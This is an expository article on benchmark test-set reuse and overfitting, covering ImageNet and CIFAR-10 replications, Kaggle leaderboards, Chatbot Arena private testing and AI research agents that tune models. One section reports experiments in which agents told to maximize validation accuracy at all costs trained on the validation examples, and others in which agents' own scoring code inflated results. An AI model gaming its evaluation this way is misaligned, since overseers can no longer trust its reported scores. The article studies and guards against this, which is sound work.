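1. They found the search word behind each CIFAR-10 image and listed the 25 most common words for each of the ten classes. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a set of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.
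2. One researcher followed the original labelling instructions and picked about 9,000 unused images for those words. A second researcher removed the unclear ones.
3. They drew about 2,000 images, with each search word as common as in CIFAR-10, and removed near-copies.
4. Only then did they run any classifiers on the new images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to match ImageNet's public validation set, which researchers use as a test set. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the ImageNet team had also used. Paid online workers saw 48 pictures at a time, including some originals, and marked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies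 matched those of the originals, for a total of 10,000.

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, and its last column contains calculated values explained below.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Expected if all new images were equally harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
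| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10: early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10: random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

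Three things could cause such a drop. Sampling error could lower the new scores, but with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point at most. The old scores could be too high because researchers had fitted their classifiers to the old test set, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. Or the new images could be harder to classify, which they call the distribution gap.

To tell the last two apart, they looked at how the drop varied between classifiers. Later classifiers came after more years of tuning on the old test set. If part of their progress applied only to those images, each point gained on the old set should bring less than a point on the new one. Instead it brought more, and the scores lay close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

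CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

In the 2018 study, retuning the usual hyperparameters for the new CIFAR-10 images recovered only about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to harder images.

Slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because harder images can produce them without any difference in how well classifiers cope. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill. The chance of a correct answer follows a normal curve in the difference between the two. If the new images are harder by the same amount throughout, then

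Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and d is the added difficulty. Setting d to 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet gives the last column of the table, which is within about a point of every measured score. A near-perfect classifier loses few points to harder images and a mediocre one loses many, which makes the line steeper than 1. So newer classifiers probably aren't better at handling unfamiliar images. But they aren't clearly worse either, as they would be if overfitting had built up over the years.

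Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out overfitting that inflated every score by the same amount. Such overfitting is unlikely to be large on CIFAR-10, since Fregonara and colleagues gained only 0.12 points there by choosing among 30 configurations on test data.

### Why were the new images harder?

Accuracy on the new images depended heavily on how they were chosen. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates and checked all the labels by hand. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had marked, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the most frequently marked images in each class. It was 11.8 points below on the matched set, so the choice of images alone moved accuracy by about 14 points.

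The matched set was harder than the original, even though its slightly higher average selection frequency (73% compared with 71%) suggested it would be about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain that the frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers had seen each image. An image that 60% of all workers would mark has a 17% chance of getting at least eight marks out of ten. Flickr returns many such images, whereas the ImageNet team had already filtered most of them out. A Flickr image with eight marks is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with eight marks to have got them by chance, so choosing test images this way introduced the same kind of selection bias that arises in choosing models.

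Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

Engstrom and colleagues' correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope in their data from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the true slope could be slightly below 1. If it were 0.92, about two of the 26 points between AlexNet and the best network would apply only to the old images. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could also include some overfitting, which Engstrom and colleagues can't separate from other causes.

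Another explanation is that many photographs show several objects while ImageNet accepts only one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new images and 16% of the originals. Under the usual scoring, the 315 classifiers tested were roughly 6 to 14 points less accurate on the new images. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and for 78 classifiers it was below one point.

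The difference between 48% and 16% may be exaggerated, because the labels for the two sets came from separate projects. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier study that reviewed 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the originals. If the new set's extra labels were assigned more generously, accepting them would shrink the gap too much.

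The images also differ in age. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, while the ImageNet team collected all of theirs before 2012. These explanations probably overlap, so their effects can't simply be added up. For example, workers may hesitate over a picture because it contains several objects.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

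Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test of overfitting, because Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only the public score until the deadline, and the private score decides the winner. A model overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part, and because the split is random, harder images can't explain the drop.

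In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For each of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over all submissions. In all but five, the average gap was between −2 and +2 percentage points and was negative about as often as positive, as you would expect from chance.

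Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so they also looked at the top tenth. In the competition with the most submissions (35,247), public and private scores still agreed closely. In two of the other three largest competitions, the two scores differed by about a point. Public scores were too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases and too low in one on speech recognition.

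A finer test did find signs of overfitting in the four largest competitions. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely each gap would be under a random split. Improbably large gaps were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, the pattern overfitting would produce. But the test assumes a separate random split for every submission, when all entrants share one. With hundreds of thousands of examples, it also detects gaps too small to matter.

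The five competitions with larger gaps all had unusual test data:

- In one on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts weren't equivalent random samples.
- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people.
- One had just 90 public test examples.
- Two had private test sets of only 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Leaving out the non-random split is reasonable, but selection bias should be largest on small test sets, so the study is good evidence only for large ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

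Kaggle entrants also know that a hidden score will decide the prize, so they have a reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard. A researcher who publishes a score on ImageNet's validation set has no such reason, so the Kaggle results may not fully apply to academic benchmarks.

### Why has reuse done so little harm?

The size of a test set partly determines how much reuse can inflate scores. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 0.19 points. If someone tried 1,000 equally good classifiers with independent errors and kept the best, its score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. The drops on new test sets were many times larger. Only a search that used earlier scores very efficiently could inflate the result much further, and the attacks that do this are very different from ordinary research.

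Classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, so picking the one with the best test score inflates that score less than if their mistakes were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both classifiers in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce the selection bias by a little over a third.

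Mania and colleagues then calculated how many classifiers could be tested on the ImageNet validation set with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. The standard bound allows about 257,000, and accounting for the classifiers' similarity raises this to about a million. The limit rises to about 100 million under the further assumption that some images are easy for every classifier and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Mistakes on the harder images aren't fully independent, because classifiers share some of those too, but this probably makes the real limit higher.

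These numbers apply to classifiers chosen in advance. If each classifier can depend on earlier scores, even a limit of 100 million classifiers is too low for three rounds of testing in the worst case. Similarity between models can explain the mild overfitting only if real researchers choose from far fewer possibilities. Recht and colleagues suggest they do, because standard training methods may produce a limited range of models.

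The number of classes also affects how easily a test set can be overfit. On a yes/no question, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it rules out only one possibility. When Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet, starting from a good classifier's scores for all 1,000 classes helped very little, and they did better only after limiting each image to a few top guesses. They doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later gave the maximum possible overfitting for any number of classes.

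Having many classes can't be the main reason for the low overfitting on Kaggle, though. Forty of the 120 competitions used ROC AUC, which normally applies to two classes, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in those either. They had only overall scores for these competitions and couldn't calculate error bars, so they could have missed a small effect.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

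Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. Each user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that the operators let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. The paper reports that one company tested 27 private variants.

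In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64% of the votes. They also submitted several variants to the real Arena and report that this gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

Selection bias probably explains only part of the 100 points. If ten variants were equally good, their ratings would differ only by chance. With 3,000 votes each against equally strong opponents, for example, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the best of the ten would be rated about 10 points too high. A 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, so with that many votes, most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the answers. A company that releases the winning variant keeps that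 part of the gain, but the contest is still unfair to companies that could submit only one model.

The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputes the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, calling one claim unsupported by evidence and defending the leaderboard's integrity. LMArena also says the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That answers a separate complaint, that some companies' models get more votes than others, but doesn't settle whether private testing is fair.

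The critics also had an interest, because their own model, Aya Expanse, was on the Arena. In a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, they say they contacted the operators in November 2024 because the Arena was showing Aya Expanse less often than commercial models. They learned about the private testing during those discussions.

Memorized answers probably don't explain the advantage on the Arena, because users write their own questions and there is no answer key. Memorization is harder to rule out on benchmarks with fixed questions. A language model may do worse on new questions because its developers tuned it on the old ones, its training text contained the old answers, or the new questions are harder.

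Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of memorization by using the same language models before and after the harness search. The models had memorized the same material both times, so any consistent change in scores had to come from the new harness. The average score on tasks not used in the search stayed the same.

### Valid rankings and valid scores

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the models near the top of a benchmark's ranking can still be better than those below them, even when their scores aren't close to their accuracy on new data.

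*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for a valid score. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, and there must be enough of them. Reusing the test set breaks the first condition, and a shift in the data breaks the second. Models can still be ranked correctly if either problem affects all of them about equally.

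The ImageNet replication fits Hardt's view well. Depending on how Recht and colleagues chose the images, average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original to 2 points above it, so an ImageNet score is a poor estimate of accuracy on other photographs. Yet ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place on the matched set and AlexNet in 64th. The first-place network fell to third and the fourth-place network rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart. Rankings are more likely to stay stable when accuracies range from 21% to 83%, and this stability doesn't show that the order of networks with similar accuracies is reliable.

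On Kaggle, scores can be a more reliable sign of overfitting than rankings. Hundreds of entrants may have nearly the same public score, so a difference of a tenth of a point on the private data can move someone many places. Roelofs and colleagues point out that rankings can change this way without any overfitting, so they compared scores instead.

Chatbot Arena is a harder case for Hardt's view, because its ratings are meaningful only relative to other models and private testing helped some companies more than others. The same problem appeared in controlled experiments, where tuning on the test set changed the rankings far more when only one architecture benefited than when all of them did. A reused test set can still rank models when the gaps between them are large and every entrant has had similar opportunities to tune on it, but it is much less reliable when one entrant has had 27 attempts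 and another has had one.

A stable ranking can also depend on what the benchmark counts as success. Anzaku and colleagues made pictures by pasting several objects onto a black background, then ranked their 315 classifiers by how well each one's top guesses covered all the objects. A classifier that ranked 81st on the original ImageNet images ranked tenth on these pictures. Someone who needs to recognize everything in a photograph could therefore pick the wrong model from the ImageNet leaderboard, even if nobody had tuned on the ImageNet test images.

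## Do AI agents that tune models overfit the validation set?

An AI agent can tune a model for hundreds of rounds on one validation set with little overfitting if the set has thousands of examples and the agent sees only the model's score on it. Agents do much worse when they compute their own scores, can read the validation examples, or have only a few cases to validate on.

These agents do the spam developer's whole job. An agent writes training code, runs it, reads the validation score, edits the code and tries again. It can change the learning rate, switch to another kind of model or rewrite the preprocessing, so its search space is every program it might write. Each attempt also depends on earlier scores, and in the worst case this kind of reuse can make a validation set useless.

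*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 18 research tasks and 100 attempts at each. The agents saw only validation scores, and at the end the benchmark tested the version with the best validation score once on hidden data. The simplest agent keeps a change if the validation score improves and undoes it otherwise. It improved the test score by an average of 0.192 of the metric's full range, almost as much as the best agent, which searches a tree of versions and averaged 0.193.

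### What do agents lose by trusting validation scores?

Much of the evidence comes from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent trains a model for each competition and earns a medal if the model's test score would have won one against the human entrants. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of searching through versions of a solution in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their best combination raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on the benchmark's easier subset.

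The agents still lost medals when they used validation scores to choose which version to enter. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points in the 2025 experiments.

Better validation couldn't win all of those medals, because choosing the best of many test scores is itself tuning on the test set. Some of the versions chosen this way scored well only by luck, which no validation procedure can predict. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what a better choice among the same versions could gain.

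### Is it overfitting or an unreliable score?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scores themselves. In earlier systems, each version of the code could make its own validation split and report its own score. One version might use five-fold cross-validation and the next a single split. A lucky split or a bug could therefore make a bad version look like the best one, and the search would go on to build on it. They replaced this with a fixed procedure:

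1. Before the search, a program randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final selection. Every version uses the same division.
2. The agent sees only the training labels. When it submits a version, a separate program runs the code and returns its score on the search data.
3. When time runs out, the program enters the version with the best score on the selection data, which has played no part in the search.

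They ran eight agents in parallel on 30 of the competitions for 72 hours, with three runs per competition. The table shows the average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants that the system beat.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents make their own splits and report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are about four points. With the fixed procedure the system kept improving, and without it progress stopped after the first day.

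Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noisy, inconsistent scoring more than overfitting. The versions with the best search scores kept improving on the test set, whereas they should have got steadily worse if the agents had gradually fitted their code to the search data. Choosing on the untouched selection data also made only a marginal difference. In some cases, a bug in the evaluation code gave a perfect validation score on any split, which no later version could beat.

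The three-hour results support the same conclusion. The fixed procedure was already 16.5 points ahead by then, compared with 15.0 at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72. Overfitting from repeated use of one set should start small and grow, whereas unreliable scores do harm from the start. This isn't conclusive, because eight agents may have tried many versions in three hours.

A search that keeps the version with the luckiest split has selection bias, even if the problem is called noise. The experiment is evidence against a more specific claim, that the agents learned the peculiarities of one fixed set of examples.

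The result is compatible with the finding by Nagler and colleagues that a new validation split for every configuration often leads to a better model. They drew all their splits at random in the same way and scored every configuration with the same correct code. When agents write the validation code, the mistakes differ in size from version to version, and the version with the worst mistake may get the highest score.

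The comparison also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effects of the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring. The separate selection data seem to have mattered least. Even with the fixed procedure, choosing by test score would have added about four percentile points at 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting could still appear when agents get more computing time.

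So far, longer searches have produced better results. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions with a 48-hour limit, more than with a shorter limit, though it tested each limit only once. Like the official leaderboard, its comparison leaves out entries that used feedback from the test set.

### Can better validation close the gap?

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the selection gap. This is the percentile rank of the version with the best test score minus that of the version with the best validation score. On 29 MLE-bench competitions with a 24-hour limit, the gap was 1.9 points when one agent worked in a single long session, 6.8 points when independent sessions each produced one version, and 2.2 to 4.0 points when each session built on an earlier one.

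A likely reason is that a single session usually scores all its versions on the same split, while independent sessions each design their own, so the harness has to rank scores that aren't comparable. If so, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of versions, but Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test that. Another of their results is hard to explain this way. Three agents working in parallel had a gap of 4.0 points, while three that could also message each other had a gap of 9.7.

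They also tried three remedies for independent sessions, with a 12-hour limit:

- **Strict instructions** tell the agent how to validate without leaking data.
- **A shared baseline** is a simple solution with a carefully designed validation split, which every later session starts from.
- **A hidden split** holds back some labelled data before the session starts and keeps those labels from the agent.

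| | Rank when chosen by validation score | Rank when chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Hidden split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The shared baseline had the smallest gap but the lowest final rank. It made the best versions worse, probably because every session started from the same simple solution, and that left less to lose by choosing badly. A developer should therefore compare final results rather than gaps. Only the strict instructions improved the final result, by just over one point. Brilliantov and colleagues say they had too few runs to draw strong conclusions.

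The hidden split had a much smaller effect here than the fixed procedure had in *AIRA2*, possibly because independent sessions never build on each other. A falsely high score then does harm only if that version is chosen at the end, while in an evolving population it can also misdirect the rest of the search. The hidden split also left less data for training. As tested, it isn't a practical remedy, because it relied on the benchmark's own scripts to divide the data, and a person would have to write new scripts for each new problem.

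### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

MLE-bench mixes overfitting with bugs and inconsistent splits. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, removed those complications by scoring every model with the same code on the same validation set. They used eight datasets, on tasks ranging from predicting income from census records to training a small language model. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or five million tokens of text for the language model. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

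Their first experiment used three agents, all running a Claude Opus model:

1. The explorer tuned a model for up to several hundred rounds and saw the validation score each time.
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, the compressor read its records and summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
3. The reproducer got the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It trained a model from scratch.

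If the explorer had succeeded by fitting peculiarities of the validation set, the reproducer should have done worse, because 32 tokens couldn't hold that much detail. The reproducer's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test on the language model, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not when compressed to eight.

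The 5% margin is generous because, at 94% accuracy, it allows a drop of nearly five points, far more than most selection effects measured on large datasets. On film-review sentiment, reproducers with a blank summary reached 91.1%, which would have passed against the 94.3% reached by the best model in a related experiment. The test was harder to pass on an artificial gene-expression dataset, where the corresponding figures were 61.8% and 74.9%.

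A holdout set that no agent saw provides better evidence. The explorer's scores on it stayed close to its validation scores throughout the search on all eight datasets.

In the second experiment, the explorer was told only whether each new model beat the best one so far. This is a one-bit version of the Ladder, which publishes a rounded score. On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on the holdout data as with full scores. This is less surprising given that it was instructed to keep a change that improved the score and undo one that didn't, which takes only one bit to decide. The simplest agent in *FML-bench* works the same way.

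### How a short description limits overfitting

The one-bit experiment also comes with a guarantee, which builds on the limit for models fixed in advance. Suppose the choice of model depends on the validation data only through a message of k bits. There are 2ᵏ possible messages. For given training data and random seeds, each message leads to one particular model, so in principle anyone could list all 2ᵏ models before drawing the n validation examples. For such a list, Hoeffding's inequality gives

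P(at least one is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 · 2ᵏ · e^(−2nε²)

It doesn't matter how cleverly the agent picks the message, because the limit covers the whole list. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 5,000 examples and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.9 points for a model fixed in advance, 3.3 points for a 10-bit message and 8.5 points for a 100-bit message.

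Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh the agent has learned only which six of the other 49 attempts were improvements. That is one of about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits. For the limits to hold for all seven improvements at once, each gets a seventh of the 5% chance of error. The limit is then 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. If the agent saw exact scores instead, the limit would be more than 20 points by the 50th attempt.

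A tighter inequality roughly halves these limits when accuracy is near 94%. On the five classification datasets, the resulting margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. The guarantee holds only if the developer sets the number of attempts and the number of improvements in advance.

The 32-token summaries have no useful guarantee of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry more than 500 bits, which gives a limit of about 20 points for 5,000 examples. This count treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although most are nonsense. Giving more weight to plausible summaries would tighten the limit, but Bertran and colleagues say how to assign those weights is an open question.

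They took the idea of using description length from Arora and Zhang (2021), who wanted to estimate in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* how far published models had overfitted public test sets. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The description length is the number of bits this expert needs to reproduce the model. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because momentum is older than ImageNet. But the expert would need an explanation of batch normalization, which came later and may have become popular because it raised ImageNet scores.

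By their count, an expert who already knows AlexNet, the 2012 network whose training methods ResNet-152 inherited, needs 426 bits to reproduce ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the correct label on 4.49% of the 50,000 validation images, and the upper bound on its true error rate is 7.39%. Describing the inherited methods too raises the length to 729 bits and the bound to 8.49%.

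The Claude agents' training text probably includes many papers whose methods researchers tuned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so information about those benchmarks can reach the final model without passing through the summary or the one-bit answers. Scores on the holdout set can't show this, because Bertran and colleagues split the usual evaluation data in half to make the validation and holdout sets, and past tuning would raise the scores on both. The artificial gene-expression data avoid this problem, and all four summaries for that dataset passed.

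### When the agent can read the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They let the explorer open the validation examples and labels, and told it to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". They also shrank the validation sets for five of the eight datasets. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

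At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had trained on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, and others trained on them alone in a second phase.

For all 38 of these results, the reproducers fell more than 5% short of the explorer, even with 128-token summaries. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. Failure to reproduce is therefore a good warning sign of blatant overfitting, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect a score inflated by one or two points.

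This differs from leakage through selection because the labels were used in training. A developer can prevent it by denying the agent access to the validation files, as Bertran and colleagues did in their main experiments.

### When there are only six cases

An agent can also overfit badly without training on the validation examples. Full benchmarks for agents that operate a desktop computer are expensive to run, so *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full benchmark.

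In one experiment, researchers gave a coding agent the results of six models and asked it to write a better method for choosing 32 tasks and estimating a model's full score from them. They validated each method by leave-one-out cross-validation over the six models. The agent saw the average prediction error and tried again. It never saw the results of a seventh model, which served as the test.

Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for the seventh model, the only test model, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With one test model, that small rise means nothing, but the apparent improvement of 2.4 points didn't carry over to the test model.

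The method has to work for new models, so each model counts as only one validation case, even though it had results on many tasks. That left six cases in the validation set. The coding agent could write any program, and it isn't hard to find one that predicts six scores almost perfectly.

Aggarwal and colleagues' final method may also have benefited from luck. They chose it after repeated validation of the same kind, on nine models for the OSWorld benchmark. With 50 tasks, its average error was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for random sampling across difficulty levels. But its error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, no better than random sampling with 50. They had picked 50 because that many tasks ranked the models reliably, but the low error at 50 is probably chance.

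### What separates the mild cases from the severe ones?

Whether an AI agent overfits the validation set depends mostly on what it can access. An agent that sees only a score can raise it only by finding better models or by trying enough variants that one scores well by chance. An agent that can read the labels can train on them, and one that writes its own scoring code can raise the score through a mistake it never notices. More validation examples don't protect against such a mistake.

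If a separate program computes the score, the main concern becomes the number of independent cases. Hundreds of rounds of tuning did little harm with 5,000 examples or more, but 34 rounds were enough to overfit six. With six cases, even for one method fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees with 95% confidence that the validation score is within 55 points of the true score on a 100-point scale. The cases also have to match the intended use, so a method meant for new models needs many models in its validation set.

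The intermediate case, with a few hundred examples and an agent that sees only the score, is less clear. Bertran and colleagues shrank some validation sets to this size, but they also let the agent read the examples, so the effect of the smaller set can't be separated from the effect of reading it. Ordinary Bayesian searches overfit noticeably with 100 to 500 examples, and an agent that can rewrite the whole program has more freedom than they do.

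The variety of the validation tasks may also matter. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's code. They graded each rewrite on three families of tasks, using data hidden from the agent being tested. But the rewriting agent saw the grades, so they were validation scores for that agent.

It proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best grade, from 0.703 to 0.778 in total. The final version also beat the original on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the grading tasks. But on two of the four, an earlier version from step 47 beat the final one from step 85, despite its lower grade.

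## How can a final test set be kept unused?

Tuning a model on a test set requires scores from it, so most protections limit who gets those scores, how often and in how much detail. These limits don't help if the set is too small to detect the difference that matters, or if a careless split has put examples closely related to the test examples into the training data.

### Restricting access to the scores

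The strongest protection is to give the labels to somebody else. Public labels make it easy to tune on the test set, as Koleiev and colleagues showed on the TDC leaderboards. An organizer who keeps the labels can have entrants upload predictions, which takes few resources, but entrants see the test inputs and could label them by hand. Running the entrants' code on an offline machine also hides the inputs, but the organizer has to provide the computing power and entrants have to hand over their models. The organizer can also query a model that stays on its owner's server, but that server receives every test input.

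Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) used such queries in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* to rebuild the leaderboard of a 2015 toxicity prediction competition. The new leaderboard sends the 647 original test compounds to each entrant's model and computes the scores centrally. This also prevents people from testing on altered copies of the test set. Later benchmark collections had replaced the test compounds and filled in missing labels with zeros, so scores from different papers were no longer comparable.

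The drawback of hidden labels is that outsiders can't correct them. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, has a public development set and a hidden test set. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the development set has errors, so many that the development ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. The hidden test set may have similar errors, but outsiders can't check for them.

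Submission limits reduce the feedback each entrant gets. With 400 uploads, the random-answer attack on 4,000 yes/no questions gained 10 points. Twenty uploads would gain about 2 points, but two a day for three months would still gain nearly 7. A team can get around the limits by opening several accounts. The limits also don't restrict the number of teams, so the winning score still has some selection bias.

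Organizers can also make scores less informative by rounding them, or by publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. Releasing scores once a week limits a three-month competition to about 13 rounds of feedback. This slows ordinary tuning, but neither rounding nor delay stops the random-answer attack. Honest entrants also get slower, vaguer feedback.

A private set that the organizer scores once, after the deadline, gives entrants no feedback to tune on. Scores on it can't reveal flaws it shares with the public data, such as the giveaway answer option that agents learned to exploit in the mathematics benchmark. Entrants also can't correct a mistaken upload, so organizers should provide a few practice examples for checking the format.

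A developer working alone can at least keep an access log by having the script that scores models on the test set record the date, model version and result of each run. The log doesn't prevent anyone from using the test set, and it misses evaluations on a copy of the file. But readers can see from it how many times the test set was used, which they need to know to judge the score.

Even if the test set stays unopened until the final evaluation, a developer could choose the metric or drop awkward examples after seeing the result. Writing an analysis plan beforehand, which researchers call preregistration, prevents this if the developer follows the plan. For the spam filter, the plan would name the model file, the threshold of 0.6, the main metric, the rule for unreadable messages and the score needed for release. If something unexpected happens, such as a corrupted file, the developer has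 to depart from the plan and say so.

A plan is only convincing if readers can tell that it came before the run. A public registry can provide an independent date. Sunaryono instead stored each plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash shows that the plan hasn't changed, but readers have to trust his own records of when he wrote it.

### How large should the final set be?

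Suppose one classifier has a true accuracy of 80% and another 82%. By a common standard, a significance test should find a difference between equally good classifiers at most 5% of the time, and should detect the real 2-point difference at least 80% of the time. Both requirements are met when the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors. The 5% limit sets the threshold at 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 above that for the measured difference to exceed the threshold on four test sets in five.

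If each classifier has its own n test examples, the squared standard error of the difference is (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/n, or 0.3076/n. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 gives

n = 2.8² × 0.3076 / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

for each classifier, or 12,000 examples in total.

Testing both classifiers on the same examples takes far fewer. If both are right or both are wrong on an example, it doesn't help to show which is better. What matters is D, the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right:

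n = 2.8² × (D − 0.02²) / 0.02²

| Share of examples that only one classifier gets right | Shared test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 31% (independent errors) | 6,000 |
| 15% (the average pair of ImageNet classifiers) | 2,900 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 4% (two similar versions of one model) | 780 |

The developer can estimate D on validation data without opening the test set.

With 2,000 shared examples and D at 10%, only the better classifier would be right on about 120 examples, and only the worse one on about 80. If the two were equally good, each of those 200 examples would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test. The separate 95% confidence intervals, 78.2% to 81.8% and 80.3% to 83.7%, overlap, so a developer who compared them would miss the difference.

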